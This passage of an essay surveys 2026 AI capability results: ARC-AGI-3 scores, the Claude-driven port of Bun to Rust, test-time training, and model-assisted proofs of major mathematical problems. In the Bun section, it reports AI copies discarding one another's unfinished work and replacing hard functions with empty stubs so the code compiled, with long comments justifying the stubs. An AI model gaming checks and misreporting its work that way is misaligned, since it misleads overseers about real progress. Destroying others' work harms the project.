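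ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to measure learning within a task. A system has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how far it gets and how many actions it needs. People can solve all of the games.

Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 until the summer of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% at a cost of more than $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reports that models in Anthropic's Fable class reached about 20%. On July 24, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, the highest score at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

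OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since solved almost the entire test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two kinds of memory, using the same weights for both. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts it when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Cost | Score with preserved reasoning | Cost |
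|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

A larger budget doesn't explain these gains. With notes only, the best run was also the cheapest, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. With preserved reasoning, Astra did almost as well at the lowest thinking setting as at the highest. More thinking per move helped a lot only when the model's memory was poor.

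New weights account for much of the rise from 1.5% to 62.7%, since all of these models had to rely on their own notes. ARC Prize had changed its instructions to encourage such notes when it tested Opus 4.8, and planned to use the new instructions for later models. Better memory then took Astra from 62.7% to nearly 100%. These results don't show what Opus 4.8 would have scored with preserved reasoning, so poor notes may also explain some of the gap between the models.

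Astra's notes were unusually compact. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for a planned move. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs that stored the rules. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to fight guards and predict patrols.

With preserved reasoning and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra thus passed a narrow version of the test in which a frozen model must master an unfamiliar game after about as much play as a person needs. The result is also direct evidence against the view that language models can learn only from huge numbers of examples.

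But Astra was much more expensive. If the total covers the 55 games in the test set, the best run cost about $340 per game, while human participants received about $18 for each game they completed. The games are small, with fixed rules and a definite goal, and learning one in a single session is much easier than building expertise over months. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI.

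### The Bun port

A large software project is a better test of continuity. Jarred Sumner, who created the popular JavaScript-running program Bun, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

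The copies wrote 690 million tokens, almost 1.8 times the output of the 90-day run. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would take 160 days to produce that many. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

No copy could hold the whole project in its context window, so the copies shared knowledge through files, mainly a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and a table showing how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Up to 64 copies worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another fixed them.

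The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning. The lack of shared memory helped here, because a reviewer that hadn't seen the author's arguments was less likely to accept them.

Sumner was closely involved throughout. Before the translation began, Sumner decided to convert the whole program at once while keeping its structure, and spent about three hours discussing the guide with Claude. The procedure first ran on three files. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the outputs and changed the instructions when something went wrong.

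Soon after the full translation started, for example, copies of Claude began running commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands. Later, copies got the program to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

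A person could therefore use text to give the copies lasting feedback, something Patel had found missing in language models. Correcting one instruction changed the behavior of every copy faster than retraining could have. But a person noticed the problems and wrote the corrections, so the project doesn't show that the copies would have done so themselves.

The port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and one of them came from a forgotten note. A copy had set a limit to 64 as a placeholder "until Phase B". The note stayed in the code, but no later copy replaced the placeholder. As a result, the program could store only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

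The new version of Bun was good enough to use. Willison (2026), a software developer, found it in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The project shows that frozen models can work coherently on a very large job for 11 days, but the job suited them unusually well. The old program specified what the new one should do, and a test suite with more than a million checks showed where it failed. Most of the project's memory was in the code and the tests. A team developing a new scientific theory wouldn't have an original to copy or a test suite to run.

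### Updating the weights during the task

Test-time training gives a model another way to remember, by changing its weights while it works on a particular problem. The main example is TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, applied to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Each of its 50 rounds has four steps:

1. The software picks eight earlier solutions, favoring good ones but also some that it has explored less.
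2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each of them.
3. A program scores all 512 attempts and saves the promising ones.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the best ones more likely.

The original weights stay in place, and the training changes a small set of weights added to them. A full run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with score R an influence proportional to

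e^(βR)

where a larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. Suppose three attempts score 1 and a fourth scores 2. With β = 2, the fourth gets 71% of the total influence, compared with 40% if influence were proportional to the score. The software adjusts β as the run goes on.

The clearest result came from a competition to write a fast program for a graphics processor. All the AI methods in this comparison used the same model and made 25,600 attempts:

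| Method | Running time of the best program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Separate attempts, frozen weights | 5,352 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no reuse of earlier solutions | 5,329 |
| TTT-Discover's training, no reuse of earlier solutions | 5,274 |
| Reuse of earlier solutions, frozen weights | 2,061 |
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| TTT-Discover | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the best program 2.6 times as fast, even with frozen weights. Adding the training made it another 1.7 times as fast, enough to beat the best human. Training without reusing solutions brought almost no improvement. As in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, saved text accounted for most of the improvement, and changing the weights added to it.

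Training helped less on other problems. On a problem in biology, TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and a search with frozen weights scored 0.70, both above the previous best of 0.64. On a problem posed by Erdős, where a smaller bound is better, TTT-Discover improved the record from 0.380924 to 0.380876, but 25,600 separate attempts with frozen weights also beat the old record, reaching 0.380906. On another mathematical problem, TTT-Discover fell short of the existing record.

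The method also needs a score that can rise gradually. If every attempt at a proof gets the same failing score, the training can't favor the attempts that came closest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important next step is to extend the method to problems with only pass-or-fail results and problems that no program can score.

### Whether it is still the same model

After its first round, TTT-Discover no longer uses the original weights of gpt-oss-120b, so its success on the graphics program is not evidence that the model with its original weights only needed more time. With frozen weights and the same number of attempts, the model stayed well behind the best human.

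Someone who pays for three months of compute might still reasonably consider test-time training one more way to use inference compute. Nobody gave the model new examples or a better architecture. It learned from its own attempts and their scores, much as a person learns from practice, and we consider someone the same person after three months of practice.

However, people supplied the training method, and the choice of method mattered. They also had to supply a way to score the attempts. The same is true of many scaffolds, so needing human help isn't enough to distinguish a different system from a model given more time.

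The boundary is harder to draw when only part of a system learns. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a method that trains a small model to suggest high-level changes, while a much larger frozen model writes the solutions. The system as a whole has learned, even though the larger model hasn't changed. Astra's game programs are a milder case, because they changed what the system could do without changing any weights.

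The question is clearer if we separate what a fixed set of weights can achieve from what a developer can achieve by starting with those weights and using three months of compute. TTT-Discover is mainly evidence about the second. It suggests that today's architecture can learn during a task, which weakens the case for an entirely new design. But it trains the model for one problem, without trying to preserve or improve its other abilities. Patel's ideal video editor would have to keep learning across many jobs, often from comments that no program could turn into a score.

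## What very large runs have produced on open problems and research tasks

The closest real tests of the thought experiment come from mathematics. Between May and November 2026, language models disproved a famous conjecture by Erdős, settled a 90-year-old question about fluids and proved the Riemann hypothesis. One of these runs used hundreds of times as many tokens as the 90-day run, while many other open problems took only a few hours of compute to solve. But AI companies usually changed the model, the compute budget and the amount of human help at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the extra compute contributed.

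### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid with a carefully chosen scale does better, with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n also grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the exponent sinks toward 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

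OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The old grid works because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways, which gives each grid point many neighbors at the same distance. Mathematicians study these sums with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more unit distances. To show that suitable systems exist, it used tools that specialists in algebraic number theory knew well but had not expected to matter for this problem.

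According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The company had tried it on a collection of Erdős problems. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of inference compute, and published the results as a chart. This is a good way to isolate the effect of time. But OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so the success rate was bound to rise above zero at some budget. On a problem the model failed to solve, the rate might stay at zero as compute increased.

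### Eight hours, and 650 failed ideas

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in almost any network of dots and lines, one can choose a set of loops that together run along every line exactly twice. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the prompt let the model divide the work among up to 64 agents. The prompt also included instructions not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before "even thinking of returning or giving up".

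If all 64 agents wrote 50 tokens a second for eight hours, they produced about 92 million tokens, a quarter of the number in the 90-day run. The instruction to continue may have mattered as much as the budget, because a model that stops after ten minutes can't use a large budget. The proof was short and contained few new ideas. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks a reputation for difficulty can keep experts away from a problem, and he expects models to find more easy proofs of supposedly hard conjectures.

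In August, Anthropic had an unreleased version of Claude try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself check its approaches, according to Scientific American. Staff did little more than encourage it to "keep going".

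The attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis used 31 million output tokens, according to *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026), about as many as one copy of the model would write in a week. It raised the known lower bound on the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but didn't prove the hypothesis. Anthropic called this improvement an unintended byproduct. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the full hypothesis.

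### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow that obeys them can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit within a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

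OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Its training had begun on August 28 and was still going on. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. The effort went roughly as follows:

1. The researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
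2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. It asks the same question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.
3. The researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. When a further-trained version of the model became available, the researchers switched the agents to it.
5. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them to other groups.
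6. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, 334 times as many as in the 90-day run. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would need 82 years to write that many. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens, or 41 a second. They also sent 2.7 million messages, about one per agent every 20 minutes. The total was so large because many agents worked in parallel, and none worked for longer than four days.

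OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The effort used about 300 billion tokens across all its problems. Willison calculates that these tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

The Euler result is much closer in size to the thought experiment. A hundred agents writing 50 tokens a second for 50 hours would produce 900 million tokens, a little more than two 90-day runs would. Roughly the compute in the thought experiment was therefore enough for an important open problem, although the agents used it in two days of parallel work rather than months of consecutive thinking.

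OpenAI's announcement led to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. Terence Tao (2026) traces their work to earlier results by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumors of the pair's method had reached OpenAI and that its researchers then used a model to finish the work.

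OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while OpenAI says its Euler proof was completely different.

The rumor may have affected the result even if OpenAI's account is right. It gave the researchers a reason to think the problem was solvable and worth millions of dollars of compute, although Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes at that point. A company that let a model choose its own problems might have spent the same money less well.

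On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, obtained with a great deal of help from AI, in which a singularity forms without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says the proof follows a route that experts had expected to work. The route is to find an approximate solution by computer and then show that an exact solution exists close to it.

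### Three hours per problem

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it got results on about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all those it tried. It had solved special cases of another 27% of the 372.

Each of these results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000, far too little to run another group of 10,000 agents. Even the upper figure is about 5% of the 90-day run.

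The release is better evidence of what a model can usually do than a single famous success, because OpenAI also disclosed the number of attempts. But the number of results released is not an exact count of correct proofs. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

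One of the most important results needed more compute. OpenAI's model was the first to prove that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a strip of fixed width on either side of the central region. OpenAI says this proof didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it took far more than three hours.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) estimates the compute behind several of the year's results. For nine problems with usable data, finding the solution cost about $110 on average, and translating a proof into Lean to check it cost $940. The Navier–Stokes proof cost an estimated $2.7 million, about 24,000 times as much as a typical solution. These estimates are very uncertain because AI companies publish little about their compute.

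Binder assumes that a person would need at least as long as an average mathematics paper takes, about 0.37 years of full-time research. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that time would cost about $111,000. The $110 figure excludes failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one and 9% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $1,200, which is still about 1% of the human cost.

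The October release also shows that for about what OpenAI spent on one extremely hard problem, Navier–Stokes, a model could make progress on hundreds of easier ones. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost between $100 and $1,000, together they cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an internal version of Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked all of it within a day, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

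Alpöge contributed mathematical ideas, unlike the staff who encouraged Claude in August. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. Claude took the lead from there and "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end.

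The letter gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, the method constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and repeats each of these zeros m times. A polynomial of degree D can't have more than D zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions N must satisfy

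N ≤ D/m

The limit gets tighter the more often each zero repeats. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated zeros. Claude suggested imitating them with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and worked out how long the chain should be. Alpöge expected this step to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out, but the proof's length allows a rough estimate. If a line of Lean averages ten tokens, the finished code contains 170 million tokens, and one copy of the model would need 39 days to write them at 50 tokens a second. Searching for the proof and writing any discarded code would have taken further computation.

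The timeline in Alpöge's letter covers 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on October 6 to the completed proof on November 16. This is one of the closest matches to the thought experiment in calendar time. But an expert worked with the model, and it could build on what another company's model had just discovered.

### What the budget added and what the model added

The runs varied so much in size that budget alone can't explain which ones succeeded:

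| Run | Output tokens | Compared with the 90-day run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover, July | Up to 92 million | 24% | Proved |
| Riemann hypothesis, August | 31 million | 8% | Not proved, but a related bound improved |
| Euler equations, September | About 900 million | 2.3 times | Solved |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 130 billion | 334 times | Solved |
| Typical result, October | 1 to 20 million | 0.3% to 5% | Full or partial solution |
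| Riemann hypothesis, November | Undisclosed | Unknown | Proved |

The figures for July and for the Euler equations assume that every agent wrote 50 tokens a second for the whole run.

Stronger models probably account for most of the increase in the number of solved problems. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Many of these solutions were cheap. Anyone could have spent the same $110 per problem in mid-2025, but it would have achieved far less with the models of that time, which were making news for winning gold medals in a competition for high-school students.

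A large budget appears to matter more for the hardest problems. OpenAI used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, and the strongest result in the October release apparently took much longer than the usual three hours. But nobody knows whether Navier–Stokes required that many tokens. OpenAI improved the model during the run and gave the agents a solution to a closely related problem. Its researchers also relayed promising ideas throughout. A single group with all these advantages might have found the proof with a tenth of the compute.

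The same effort also shows that a very large budget isn't always enough. About 170 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the Euler solution needed less than 1% of those tokens. OpenAI reported no solution to any other Millennium problem. It stopped much of this work early to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, so the failures don't show what the model could have done with more time.

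Comparing the two attempts on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't isolate the effect of the budget either. By November, Alpöge had supplied a promising approach, and OpenAI's October result had opened a new line of attack. Claude may also have improved, and the second attempt probably used much more compute. Any of these changes could explain why the results differed.

One objection is that AI companies attempt many problems and publicize the ones that suit their models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerously advanced AI, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss this way, because people had named it for decades as a test of such AI. Binder also finds that models have solved the best-known problems at least as often as more obscure ones. Only about a fifth of the models' solutions are explicit counterexamples, compared with a quarter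 of the solutions people found in the past decade, so models aren't succeeding mainly by searching for exceptions.

It is less clear whether language models can create new concepts. The unit distance proof connected two distant fields, and the number theorist Arul Shankar saw "original ingenious ideas" in it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom expects AI to reveal more unexpected connections and to push existing methods to their limit. That is impressive, but it is different from founding a new field. Even Noam Brown said that GPT-6 Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Tao's first impression of the Riemann proof was that it uses the full power of modern number theory. It will be hard to say how much of the proof is new until mathematicians understand its 17 million lines.

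### Beyond correct proofs

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. A likely reason is that computers can check proofs and run programs. AI companies can therefore train models on huge numbers of attempts with clear results, which is harder in creative work or ethics, as TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) notes.

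This advantage apparently lies more in training than in the runs themselves. Mathematicians checked the unit distance proof after the model had finished it, and the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof also came after the solution. Neither result came from a proof checker picking one correct answer from millions of wrong ones. Both models had to judge which ideas were promising themselves, so such judgment can work without a perfect verifier, at least in mathematics.

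But even mathematicians want more than a correct proof. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it and to say which steps are new. She criticizes OpenAI's October papers for poor attribution, serious errors and spreading 372 results over hundreds of files. Claude's version of the Riemann proof in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty". The models were superhuman at producing proofs that a computer can check, but much worse at explaining them to people.

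Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that the maintainers of real programs would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' changes that passed the tests.

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models did best on an analysis of a data center, where two Claude models matched a contractor.

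The models' mistakes on research tasks are more informative than their scores. They tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. More time doesn't help a model that stops after one attempt. A scaffold could make it continue, as the prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture did, but the model would then need to recognize its best draft. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model judges its drafts that badly, three months of revision could produce little improvement.

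Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reached a more favorable result in *TasteVal*, which tests how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always runs them, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts and took the best human attempt on each task.

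Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. If an expert's experiments took 230 hours of computing to reach some result, the model's would take about 100. This is a demanding comparison, because no single expert is likely to have been the best on all eight tasks. The result is evidence that models can do more than try things at random until something passes a check, since random trial would waste most of the experiments.

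The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before reaching the level of Opus 5.5. Like METR's trend, this one comes from new models. But TasteVal suggests one way inference time could be valuable in research. Thinking often takes less compute than running experiments, so a model that spends longer choosing the next experiment may save far more compute than it uses.

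The results from Epoch and TasteVal are compatible if models are better at investigating a question than at deciding what is worth asking or reporting. TasteVal measures progress toward a given goal, and the model can see from each experiment whether it is getting closer. Epoch's staff also judged whether a report had found the right point to make, which the model could not have checked by experiment.
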